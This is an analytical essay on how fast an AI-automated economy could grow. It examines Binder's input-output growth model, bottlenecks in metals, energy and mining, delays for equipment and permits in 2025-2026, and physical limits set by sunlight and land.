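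Suppose each machine contains 10 tonnes of steel and can either make 20 tonnes of steel a year or assemble two new machines a year. Building 100 machines a year then takes 50 machines to make the 1,000 tonnes of steel and another 50 to assemble the machines. So 100 machines build 100 machines a year. If 10 of every 100 wear out each year, the stock grows at 90% a year.

New machines start work immediately, so growth compounds continuously. A rate of 0.9 a year doubles the stock of machines in about nine months and multiplies it by e^0.9, or about 2.5, in a year. Explosive growth of 30% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.26.

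The economy grows at its maximum rate only with the right mix of industries. If 20 machines were in the steelworks and 80 in the shop, there would be enough steel for only 40 new machines a year. Sixty machines in the shop would stand idle, and growth would start at 30% and stay below the maximum until the steelworks caught up.

The effect of poorer ore on growth depends on how much of the economy's equipment is in mines. In the example, if poorer ore halves the steel that each machine in the steelworks makes, it takes 150 machines instead of 100 to build 100 a year, and growth falls from 90% to 57%. If steelmaking had needed only 4 of the original 100 machines, the same setback would have lowered growth only to 86%.

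With hundreds of industries, the balance becomes

x = A·x + D·x + λ·B·x

where x lists the output of each industry. A gives the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, D the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it needs. λ is the growth rate. Only one value of λ allows all the industries to expand together in fixed proportions, and that is the maximum growth rate.

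### The central estimate

An automated economy also has to build the robots and servers that replace human workers. Binder puts the cost of a robot body that replaces four workers at $30,000, and the cost of a server that replaces about 130 workers at $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

In the May 2026 revision, the maximum growth rate with these costs is 0.79 a year, so output doubles in ten and a half months. This assumes that plants run day and night with normal stops for maintenance. The rate would be 0.56 if plants kept the hours American plants keep now, and 1.26 if machines never stopped.

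Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, as Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The fastest-growing automated economy would instead reinvest everything. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%.

Robots and data centres together make up less than 2% of output in this economy. If both cost ten times as much, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and output would take 18 months to double. Binder describes this effect as not significant, which seems to understate it.

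Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar estimate in 2025. They argued that once AI can do all mental work, robots and robot factories built with existing physical technology could double about once a year. They expected AI to first direct human workers, raising physical output about tenfold within a few years. Later, production experience and much smaller machines would shorten the doubling time. The rapid reproduction of living cells suggests that this is possible.

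The research group Epoch AI studied the supply of robot parts instead. According to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Epoch found that production of established types of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months, and that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. A small industry can grow quickly by buying steel, motors and electricity from a much larger economy, but for the whole economy to grow at that speed, the suppliers of those inputs would have to keep up too.

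### How much harder would metals be to mine?

Binder estimates future mining costs from the metal already in use. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy with twice as much of everything would need another 800 million tonnes. To supply it, miners would have to move from ore with about 0.5% copper to ore with about 0.37%.

Binder assumes that halving the ore grade doubles the equipment needed per tonne of metal, because twice as much rock must be mined. At a grade of 0.37%, each tonne of copper needs about 1.4 times as much mining equipment as today. In an economy five times as large as today's, the grade falls to 0.25% and each tonne needs 2.0 times as much. In an economy ten times as large, the grade falls to 0.15% and each tonne needs 3.3 times as much.

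| Metal | Equipment per tonne in an economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 times today's | 1.2 | 1.4 | Hardly needed |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | Aluminium for most electrical uses |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Metal-rich nodules on the sea floor |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Weaker magnets |
| Iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Equipment that doesn't use it |

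Using poorer ores would slow iron production only a little, because the richest ores contain only about twice as much iron as the poorest. Nickel is harder to supply because very little of it lies in rich deposits. Nodules in one region of the Pacific floor hold about twice as much nickel as all the reserves on land, but no company has yet mined them commercially.

Dysprosium occurs mixed with other rare earths in roughly fixed proportions, so to get more of it, miners would have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other elements and throw away or store what they couldn't sell. One type of electrolyser, a device that makes hydrogen by splitting water, needs iridium. The world produces only 7 or 8 tonnes of iridium a year, enough for about 19 gigawatts of these electrolysers, but another type uses none.

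Some of these multipliers are large, but they barely affect growth because so little of the economy's equipment is in metal mines. If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took five times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.780. Binder estimates that realistic increases for all metals together would lower it by about 0.02.

The result is convincing for an economy two to four times the size of today's, but not for one ten times as large. Growing tenfold would require 7.2 billion tonnes of additional copper on Binder's assumption, but geological resources are only about 5 billion tonnes. They would run out when the economy was about seven times its present size, unless manufacturers used less copper in each product. Binder acknowledges that smooth extrapolation probably fails at around ten times.

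At Skinner's barrier, which lies beyond that point, the energy needed to extract copper might rise by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Binder's tests stop at a factor of 20. Extrapolating from them, a hundredfold rise in the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc would give a growth rate of about 0.63. A thousandfold rise would give about 0.22, which is below the threshold for explosive growth.

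Manufacturers would almost certainly switch to other metals first. Aluminium can replace copper even in motors and transformers if designers accept machines about 1.3 times as large, though smelting each tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity.

The required speed of mining is a bigger concern than the cost. Doubling the copper in use within a year would take 800 million tonnes, about 35 times what mines now produce annually. The earlier estimate that output could grow 14-fold before copper reserves ran out assumed that copper production rises in step with the economy. Binder instead assumes that the amount of copper in use rises in step with the economy, which requires much more mining at the start.

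### Oil runs short first

Oil supplies are harder to extend because people burn most of the oil they extract. Binder estimates that the world has extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels and could recover another 1.5 trillion. About a third of the oil used so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today.

Doubling that equipment would take another 500 billion barrels of oil, plus 200 to 500 billion for vehicles, heating and chemicals during the work. That would use about half to two-thirds of the remaining oil. An economy five times as large would need 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels in total, which is more than remains. Current methods could therefore support roughly one doubling, or a little more if producers learned to extract oil cheaply from shale rock that must be heated to release it.

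The estimate is rough. It relies on the share of world output that went to investment and on a guess that making equipment uses 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as other production. Factories also use less oil for many tasks than they did decades ago. Binder later wrote more loosely that the cheap reserves would be gone once the economy had grown severalfold.

Other fossil fuels would last longer. An economy ten times as large would use about 675 trillion of the remaining 790 trillion cubic metres of natural gas. There is enough coal for the economy to double many times, but burning that much would do catastrophic damage to the climate.

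Growth would slow much more if fuels became harder to extract than if metals did, because oil and gas companies own most of the mining sector's equipment. If extracting oil and gas took five times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. If it took twenty times as much, the rate would fall to 0.23.

The economy could avoid these costs by running on electricity. Binder replaces all fossil fuels with electricity and assumes that electric equipment needs a third as much energy as equipment that burns fuel. Each column of growth rates in the table is for a grid with a single source of power.

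| Costs of equipment | Solar with four hours of batteries | Nuclear | Wind | Solar, no storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 2030, projected | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 2035, projected | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

These rates are lower than 0.79 because solar farms, batteries and reactors require more equipment for each unit of electricity. Batteries have the largest effect, since adding four hours of storage at 2030 costs lowers the growth rate on solar power from 0.68 to 0.45. Four hours isn't enough to keep factories running through a winter night, and the table also leaves out extra power lines and backup plants. A real grid could support faster growth by combining sources, but the figure for solar with batteries may still be too high for an economy that relied mainly on solar power.

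The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the slowdown through energy payback, the time a power source takes to produce as much energy as people used to build it. If a solar farm takes a year to repay its energy, a solar-powered economy cannot grow at a rate above 1.0 a year, even if everything else is free. In general,

λ ≤ 1 / payback time

The American tables imply that an electrified economy using ordinary solar farms has a payback time of 1.57 years, counting the equipment throughout the supply chain. That limits the growth rate to 0.64 per year. Every other industry studied in the electrified economy has a payback time of about a month or less.

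### Building time and consumption

The rates so far are based on two assumptions, that equipment starts work as soon as it is made and that people consume nothing beyond what production requires. Both matter more when growth is fast.

If a factory takes two years to build, an economy growing by 3% a year is only 6% larger when the factory opens. At a growth rate of 0.79, the economy would be nearly five times as large, so tying up materials in an unfinished building would forgo much more growth. In the example with the steelworks and the machine shop, waiting half a year to install each machine would cut the growth rate from 0.90 to 0.63.

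Binder allows an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because construction crews use materials gradually, an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of building. These figures don't establish whether mines and power plants could open that quickly.

To allow for consumption, Binder uses a standard formula for how much of their income people would choose to save:

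g = (λ − ρ) / η

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly additional consumption loses value to them. The published results correspond to a ρ of about 0.1 and an η of about 1.5. With these values, people reinvest a little over half of the maximum the economy could reinvest.

In the summary, Binder doubles the cost of all mining to allow for poorer ores and the shift away from fossil fuels. This gives a growth rate of 0.70 before delays and consumption, well above the 0.45 Binder calculates for solar power with batteries. The table compares the two as annual percentages. The last two figures for solar are rough estimates based on the same delays and saving formula.

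| | Present fuels, with mining costs doubled | Solar with batteries, 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything reinvested, no delays | 101% a year | 57% a year |
| With building delays | 80% | about 49% |
| With delays and consumption | 38% | about 22% |

With present fuels, growth remains explosive after all the deductions. It falls below 30% a year with solar power and batteries, and to about 25% with nuclear power, though both are still many times today's rate. An electrified economy could pass 30% if people reinvested about 70% of the maximum, so with existing methods the growth rate depends as much on saving as on geology.

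The economy would also need time to change its mix of industries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models a shift from today's American economy, which has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories for maximum growth. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Energy production, which Binder considers the best single measure of the economy's size, grows the slowest of the important industries because power plants need so much equipment.

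If the average building delay is half a year and half of output is reinvested, energy production doubles in the first 4.3 years after full automation and doubles again in the next 2.3 years. Growth averages about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. On Binder's estimates, oil would become scarce at about the end of the first doubling, just as growth was becoming explosive, so the economy would have to start electrifying well before then.

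A slow start to investment would delay growth less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, the economy doubles in about twelve years even if investors put only 0.1% of national income each year into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes.

### Why the estimate could be too low

The calculation keeps every industry's recipe as it was in 2017, when labour was expensive and investors expected equipment to last for decades. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets those recipes change, using only methods that already exist or that American industry has used before. Binder's central range for the continuous growth rate is then 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

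The best-supported change is to stop building things that only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. This raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 if building delays are as short as automation might make them.

Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner would also allow faster growth, though this gain is less certain. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because for nearly all of those years the economy will be many times larger than when the machine was built. The AI model Claude estimated how far engineers could simplify each kind of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates.

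Older production methods could also speed up growth. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but used less machinery per tonne, so the older method can be the better choice when robots make labour cheap. Binder let a computer choose among recipes from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 comparable goods. Combined with the other changes, this raised the growth rate to between 1.7 and 1.8. However, the calculation doesn't include the effects of resource depletion on the new mix of recipes, and it is less reliable for goods that have changed more since 1947.

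The choice of energy can outweigh these gains, because better recipes for factories help much less if the power supply can't keep up. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the growth rate with offices removed and no building delays at 1.15 on present fuels, but only 0.48 if ordinary solar farms supply the power.

Binder therefore sketches a solar system designed to reproduce quickly. Its panels last one year instead of 25, so they need only a very thin layer of light-absorbing material and protective film. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. After adding the factories and the time to build them, Binder finds that the power supply could double in as little as 16 days.

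Metals would not prevent the first few doublings of automated industry. Supplying 100 terawatts, more than five times what the world uses now, would take 88 million tonnes of copper, or 9% of reserves. It would also take more iodine and caesium than today's reserves contain. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and solar panels without caesium should be possible.

But nobody has built this system, and manufacturers don't yet make its panels on a large scale. The 16-day limit also applies only to the power supply. Even if energy were free, steelworks and machine-tool factories would limit growth to about 1.5 a year with present methods.

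### Why the estimate could be too high

Recording steel and electricity in dollars causes less trouble than it might seem. In the two-industry economy, doubling the price of steel changes every dollar figure but not the number of machines that 100 machines can build. Leontief, who developed input-output tables, used them in 1945 to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the forecast was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

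A greater weakness is that the government reports equipment for only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder has to assign each industry its group's average amount of equipment per dollar of output. This makes copper mines and gravel pits look more alike than they are. Dollar tables can also hide an input that is cheap but indispensable. Chips make up about half the value of an AI data centre but very little of the automated economy's output, so a shortage of chip-making machines would barely show up in the tables even if it stopped the production of robots.

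Computing could also cost much more than Binder assumes. The tenfold increase in the test is well below the top of Carlsmith's range, where matching a human brain takes a hundred times as much computing as in the central estimate. At that level, data centres would take a large share of the economy's metal and power.

Using American data doesn't seem to distort the result much. Binder repeated the calculation with less detailed tables for 18 rich countries, assuming free labour and present working hours. The growth rate ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable. The average is 0.54, the same as the American figure. But these countries share similar technology and import many of their raw materials, so their data don't show what mining would cost if the whole world needed 35 times as much copper a year.

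People may also remain necessary for some tasks. Binder argues that if machines could do 19 tasks out of 20, the workers they replaced could all move to the remaining one, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works only if those workers can learn the remaining task and are willing to do it. Otherwise, a shortage of a few specialists, such as those who repair chip-making machines, could hold up the whole economy much sooner. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which the tasks that improve slowest hold back the rest, and find that automation speeds up growth only gradually.

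Expansion also depends on demand for the output. A physical economy growing at its maximum rate mostly makes machines that make more machines, which is worthwhile only if people eventually use them for something else. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Ordinary consumption could therefore justify three or four doublings. Known and suspected copper deposits would support about the same number, unless other materials replaced copper.

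Demand could last longer if countries or companies competed for power. Binder calculates that if two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the second's output after two years. Rivals might feel compelled to keep building regardless of what consumers wanted. But they could agree on limits, or voters could demand more consumption and less industry.

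A reader who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the analysis calculates a maximum growth rate. The calculation is strong evidence that metal ores would not prevent the first few doublings, but weaker evidence that anyone would build an economy that grew as fast as its machinery allowed.

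## Could mines, refineries and power plants be built quickly enough?

Binder's model allows about a year to put up a building. Real mines and power plants often take much longer, so a country can run short of a metal even when it has plenty in the ground. The United States has more than 275 million tonnes of copper in reserves and resources, enough for its own needs for the foreseeable future. But American mines take an average of 29 years to go from discovery to production, according to *US has second-longest mine development timeline in the world, S&P Global says*. The time companies take to open mines therefore affects how quickly an economy can reach the size its copper allows.

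### Supply in the short run and the long run

Economists measure how producers respond to a shortage using the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. It is low in the short run, when existing factories are busy, and higher once companies have had time to build new ones.

Suppose factories sell 100 transformers a month at $1 million each, and then buyers want 20% more at any given price. Buyers cut their orders by about 0.3% for every 1% rise in price. If the elasticity of supply is 0.1 in the first year, the price rises by 58% before orders match output, and the factories still sell only about 105 transformers a month. Most of the extra demand disappears because buyers wait or give up. If the elasticity is 2 after new factories have opened, the price is only 8% higher than it was originally, and sales reach 117 a month.

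In a fast-growing economy, demand keeps rising while new factories are being built. A mine takes about 16 years from discovery to production. In that time, an economy growing 3% a year expands by 60%, while one growing 30% a year becomes 67 times as large. Companies could still support fast growth by starting enough projects early, but they would have to invest for a 67-fold expansion before seeing any sign of it.

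### How long projects take

| Project | Lead time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Months, in some cases | Construction |
| Chip factory | About 2 years | Construction and equipment |
| Large transformer | 2.5 to 4 years | Queue at the factory |
| Gas turbine | 3 to 5 years | Queue at the factory |
| Grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many regions | Studies, approvals and new power lines |
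| Mine | 16 years from discovery | Exploration, studies and permits |

Van de Graaf notes that companies can build a data centre in months, much faster than utilities can expand a grid. Grid expansion is slow partly because transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, take years to arrive. POWER Magazine reports average lead times in 2025 of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. By May 2026, some high-capacity units took as long as four years to deliver, according to pv magazine (2026). Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives a lead time of 44 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that cuts off power when there is a fault.

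Manalo (2026) studied 232 mining projects for the data company S&P Global in *From Discovery to Delay*. The 203 operating mines took an average of 14 years to open, and the 29 not yet open are likely to take nearly 30. Crux Investor gives S&P's breakdown by stage for an earlier set of mines. Discovery, exploration and studies took 12.3 years, the wait before construction took 1.7, and construction took 2.3. A company with a fully studied deposit could therefore open a mine in about four years.

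Manalo says the unopened mines are taking five times as long as mines did in the 1990s. That comparison exaggerates the trend because the study covers only deposits discovered since 1990, so any of its mines that opened in the 1990s took ten years at most. S&P's earlier figures, which include some older discoveries, show a smaller increase, from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–2009 to 17.9 years for those that opened in 2020–2023.

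### Refineries and by-product metals

Average building times for refineries are hard to find, but the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* explains why new ones are slow to start up. Outside the countries that dominate refining, few companies sell the specialised machinery, so it costs more and takes longer to arrive. Engineers then need time to adjust the process until the product is pure enough for batteries, magnets or chips. Building a refinery outside the leading country costs from 20% to over 150% more, and running it costs about 50% more.

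Refining is therefore becoming more concentrated. Excluding rare earths, the largest refining country's share of each mineral averaged 72% in 2025, up from 70% in 2023, according to the IEA. That country is Indonesia for nickel and China for the other main energy minerals. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven heavy rare earths, and some carmakers elsewhere had to slow or stop production. By 2026, trade policy had made gallium and heavy rare earths about five times as expensive in Europe as in China.

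By-product metals pose a further problem because their supply depends on demand for a different metal. Suppose a zinc smelter sells $100 million worth of zinc and $1 million worth of germanium from the same ore each year. If the price of germanium triples, the smelter's income rises by 2%. The higher price may persuade other smelters to recover germanium they now throw away, but it won't pay for a new smelter, which would have to find buyers for its zinc. Once every smelter recovers its germanium, a higher price adds almost nothing to the supply.

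This matters less if the whole economy expands together, because zinc output would rise too, and germanium with it. Shortages are more likely when one industry, such as chipmaking, grows much faster than the rest.

Low profits in smelting also threaten the supply of minor metals recovered as by-products. Smelters earn a fee for processing the concentrated ore that mines send them. China has built so many smelters that the industry is competing for too little concentrate, and the benchmark fee for copper fell to zero in 2026. Smelters outside China ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2025. If some of them close, the minor metals they recover will be lost too.

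### The shortages of 2025 and 2026

The AI boom is testing how quickly supply responds. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected their investment to rise by 75% in 2026.

Memory chips had the sharpest price rise, roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from nearly four months' supply to about three weeks'. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that exchange data with the processor very quickly. Each gigabyte takes about three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

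The market research firm TrendForce forecast in *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) that memory prices would rise a further 13–18% in the third quarter of 2026. Price growth was slowing because makers of phones and personal computers could hardly afford to pay more, but supply was still tightening. Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected the leading manufacturers' supply of DRAM, the main type of memory, to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters.

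Samsung responded to the memory shortage by moving 60–70% of its memory capacity into binding multiyear contracts (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). It expected the shortage to get worse in 2027 and last through 2028. Samsung and SK Hynix are building more factories, but increasingly complex manufacturing limits how fast new capacity can open (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

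Memory makers have a reason to predict a long shortage, because such forecasts encourage customers to sign long contracts. TrendForce expects prices to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). Some investors fear a glut by 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). If TrendForce is right, the shortage will have taken three to four years to ease.

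Gas turbines will take longer. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and three companies make more than 70% of the world's supply, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*. The cost of a new gas plant has tripled since 2021. By August 2026, customers had ordered or reserved 116 gigawatts of turbines from GE Vernova, 69 from Siemens Energy and 35 from Mitsubishi (Jaffe, 2026). GE Vernova is now taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026).

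The company plans to raise its output from 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 to 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). That is about 11% growth a year, in an industry with years of guaranteed sales. High prices have also attracted competition, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Even so, Siemens Energy thinks demand could stay high until 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

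The transformer shortage began before the AI boom. Average waits rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Power transformer prices have risen by 77% since 2019. Steel and copper used to drive these prices, but Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* finds that manufacturers' profit margins on the large units have roughly quadrupled, so buyers are now paying largely to secure a delivery slot.

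Wait times for small pole-mounted transformers have fallen, partly because utilities had stockpiled them and then ordered fewer. Five years of high prices have not ended the shortage of the largest transformers. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50%, but only by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

Grid connections are scarce too. In Texas, requests to connect large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts, so most of these projects will probably never be built. Engineers still have to spend time studying the speculative requests.

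Some developers plan to generate their own power from gas to avoid the queue for a grid connection. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site plants at data centres, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because it has no grid backup. Developers who build these plants also have to wait for turbines.

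Metals also became more expensive, but AI was not the main cause. The prices of copper, aluminium and tin rose by about a third between January 2025 and April 2026. Copper reached a record price, but data centres account for at most a few percent of demand for it. Cobalt rose by around 130%, largely because the Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted exports. War in the Middle East cut supplies of helium, which chip factories need, and sulphur, which is used to make the acid that many refineries use. That acid became the largest cost of producing some metals.

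The IEA projects that copper mine output will fall 25% short of demand in 2035, based on the projects companies have planned so far. This gap need not become an actual shortage, because a higher price would bring forward more projects and persuade some buyers to use aluminium instead. The gap was 30% in the previous year's projection, and new projects in Congo and Zambia have helped to narrow it.

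Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* that electrical equipment and processing capacity, not chips, will be the main constraints on AI. The long waits for turbines and transformers support this claim, but memory chips had by far the largest price increase. The AI industry kept growing through all these shortages. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, though the industry achieved this partly by outbidding phone and laptop makers for memory. As with China's purchases of copper, that wouldn't work if everyone else grew as fast.

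### Engineering, permits and caution

Physical work causes only some of these delays. At an average mine, construction takes 2.3 of the 16 years. Manalo finds that permits are the main cause of delays at mines due to open from 2026 onwards.

The Resolution copper project in Arizona has been delayed for physical and political reasons. Its owners originally expected production to start by 2030, 35 years after the deposit was discovered, but now expect it to start in the mid-2030s. Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and federal agencies paused or withdrew permits. A court blocked the transfer of the land in 2025, then allowed it in March 2026. State permits for water, air and mine waste are still pending. The ore also lies a kilometre underground, so construction will take longer than usual.

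Permit requirements often protect something of value. Ecuador approved the Loma Larga gold mine in June 2025 and revoked its licence four months later, after farmers and Indigenous groups protested that it would endanger the region's water. Data centres face similar opposition. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019, and Dublin's grid operator froze new projects in 2022. In the second quarter of 2025, American communities blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion.

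Companies also hold back because they fear demand won't last. A factory that takes three years to open and ten more to pay for itself will lose money if the boom ends after five. In October 2025 GE Vernova's chief executive saw no justification for making more than 20 gigawatts of turbines a year, according to Utility Dive, but nine months later the company was aiming for 30. Mining companies have been cautious for longer. In 2025 they spent less on exploring for metals other than iron for the third year in a row, a total of $12.4 billion, and the share spent looking for entirely new deposits was the lowest on record (S&P Global, 2026).

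Caution would fade if investors became convinced that explosive growth was coming. GE Vernova's change of plan suggests that caution can fade within a year, but the extra turbines won't arrive until 2030.

### Hammond and Davidson

In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, the economist Samuel Hammond argues that today's institutions would not survive growth at even a fraction of 30% a year. He thinks anyone who expects growth to overcome regulation is also predicting massive violations of property rights and a change of regime. The Resolution mine is a possible example, since opening it quickly would have required the government to override the tribes and the courts.

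China's growth of 10% a year doesn't reassure Hammond, because China started from a much lower base. Hammond compares this to a car: a passenger can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be fatal. The analogy doesn't show how fast an economy would have to grow before the growth became dangerous. China was catching up by copying existing technology. A rich economy with digital labour would need another source of growth, and people disagree about whether it could find one.

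Hammond also cites Charles Jones's argument, which appears in the model by Jones and Tonetti, that the tasks hardest to improve set the pace of growth. Hammond applies this mainly to human work, but it would apply to making electrical transformers and issuing building permits too.

Davidson disagrees, arguing that raw materials have never stopped growth before and that in recent centuries people have spent only a small part of their income on them. Faster growth would come from having more labour and machinery, some of which could go into mining and refining. Davidson accepts that resources are harder to replace than the Cobb–Douglas function assumes, but thinks an economy can spend its extra output on getting more of them. On this view, sceptics should explain why a resource bottleneck would appear now.

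The shortage of farmland that Malthus described seems to have slowed growth for thousands of years, though it never put an absolute cap on output.

The historical record is also better evidence about the next tenfold increase than about later ones. World output has increased tenfold four to five times in the past 10,000 years. If we accept that resources did not stop growth in that time, the rule that Erdil and Besiroglu use for bottlenecks gives a probability of about 18% that resources will stop growth during the next tenfold increase, and 40% that they will during the next thousandfold increase.

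Those figures concern how large the economy can get, not how quickly it can get there, because earlier economies had decades or centuries to open the mines they needed. Davidson's argument is strong evidence that enough labour and capital can raise supply eventually, but weaker evidence that they can do so within two or three years.

### What could AI labour speed up?

AI could shorten most of the work that now depends on scarce specialists. It could search old geological surveys for promising sites, design mines and prepare permit applications. Venture capitalists are already funding AI for mineral exploration. Robots could drill many sites at the same time and work in new transformer and turbine factories.

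Robots could also build around the clock. If construction crews now work one eight-hour shift a day, continuous work could in principle cut the time it takes to build a mine from 2.3 years to about nine months. Another 1.7 years usually pass between the end of studies and the start of construction, so the total would be about two and a half years, close to the doubling time of an economy growing by 30% a year. Most of the remaining delay would then come from approvals and finance.

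AI would help less with permits and legal challenges. It can write an environmental assessment in a day, but opponents can use it to write objections just as fast, and judges and local communities still need time to decide. Robots also can't shorten some studies, such as one that must observe a river for a full year.

Refineries fall in between. AI could work out much of the know-how that established producers have built up over decades, but engineers would still have to run the plant and test the product before buyers trusted it.

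### Does one slow input hold up everything?

A missing part can stop a whole production line. In early 2026, a shortage of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in servers, slowed assembly so much that American cloud companies accumulated unused memory during a memory shortage, according to TrendForce. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, but carmakers had to halt production when they ran out.

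Given time, buyers of rare earths can afford to pay for solutions to supply problems, as can buyers of the trace metals in servers. Tripling the price of rare earths would add only about 0.1% to the cost of a car.

Large pieces of infrastructure are harder to avoid. Suppose every unit of economic output needed a fixed amount of power from gas turbines, and turbine capacity grew by 11% a year, the rate at which GE Vernova plans to increase its annual turbine output. The economy could then grow by only 11% a year. To grow by 30%, it would have to cut the turbine power used per unit of output by about 15% every year. Switching to solar power could achieve that for a long time, since solar plants need no turbines. Transformers are harder to avoid than turbines, because solar farms, gas plants and nuclear reactors all need them to supply a grid.

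Builders can partly avoid slow permits by going to another country. China has accounted for more than 90% of the growth in copper smelting since 2005, and its share of world capacity has risen from about 15% to 50%. Rapid growth would probably begin in places that approve and build quickly, and other governments would then have to change their rules or fall behind. But mines have to be built where the ore is, so countries that need Arizona's copper will have to wait for mines to be approved and built there.

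## What limits do sunlight, waste heat and outer space set?

Permits and queues for equipment slow growth for years or decades. Physics also sets limits that extra labour cannot remove, and we can estimate how far away they are.

### How much sunlight and land is left?

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts the Earth's supply of sunlight at about 120,000 TW, roughly 5,000 times the 23 TW of heat it says people release. Using the newer energy figure raises the ratio to about 6,300, a difference of only a third of a doubling.

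A five-thousandfold increase takes about 12 doublings. The table shows how long those doublings would take and also includes two tighter limits. Its last column uses roughly the growth rate that Binder calculates for fully automated industry.

| Limit | Room for growth | At 3% a year | At 30% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on a tenth of all land | 37 times today's energy | 122 years | 14 years | 5 years |
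| Buildings on all habitable land | 67 times today's built-up area | 142 years | 16 years | 6 years |
| All sunlight | 5,000 times today's energy | 288 years | 32 years | 12 years |

The first row assumes panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity, as current ones do, though the physical limit is about 70%. Even a tenth of the world's land is ten times the area that towns and cities cover now, and using all the sunlight would shade every crop and forest.

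An economy that ran on electricity could do the same work with less than half the energy, which leaves room for about one more doubling. This is because fossil fuels provide 86% of primary energy, but about two-thirds of their energy escapes during combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*.

Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold margin for output comes from estimates that energy use could grow by three orders of magnitude and built-up land by two. Their energy estimate, which compares 44,000 TW of sunlight with 40 TW of consumption, is too low. The sunlight figure is about a third of the one above, and the consumption figure is about twice the current one. Correcting both gives nearly four orders of magnitude. Their land estimate compares 1.5 million square kilometres of built-up land with 100 million that are habitable. Land is the tighter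 limit, but it is less strict because people can build upwards.

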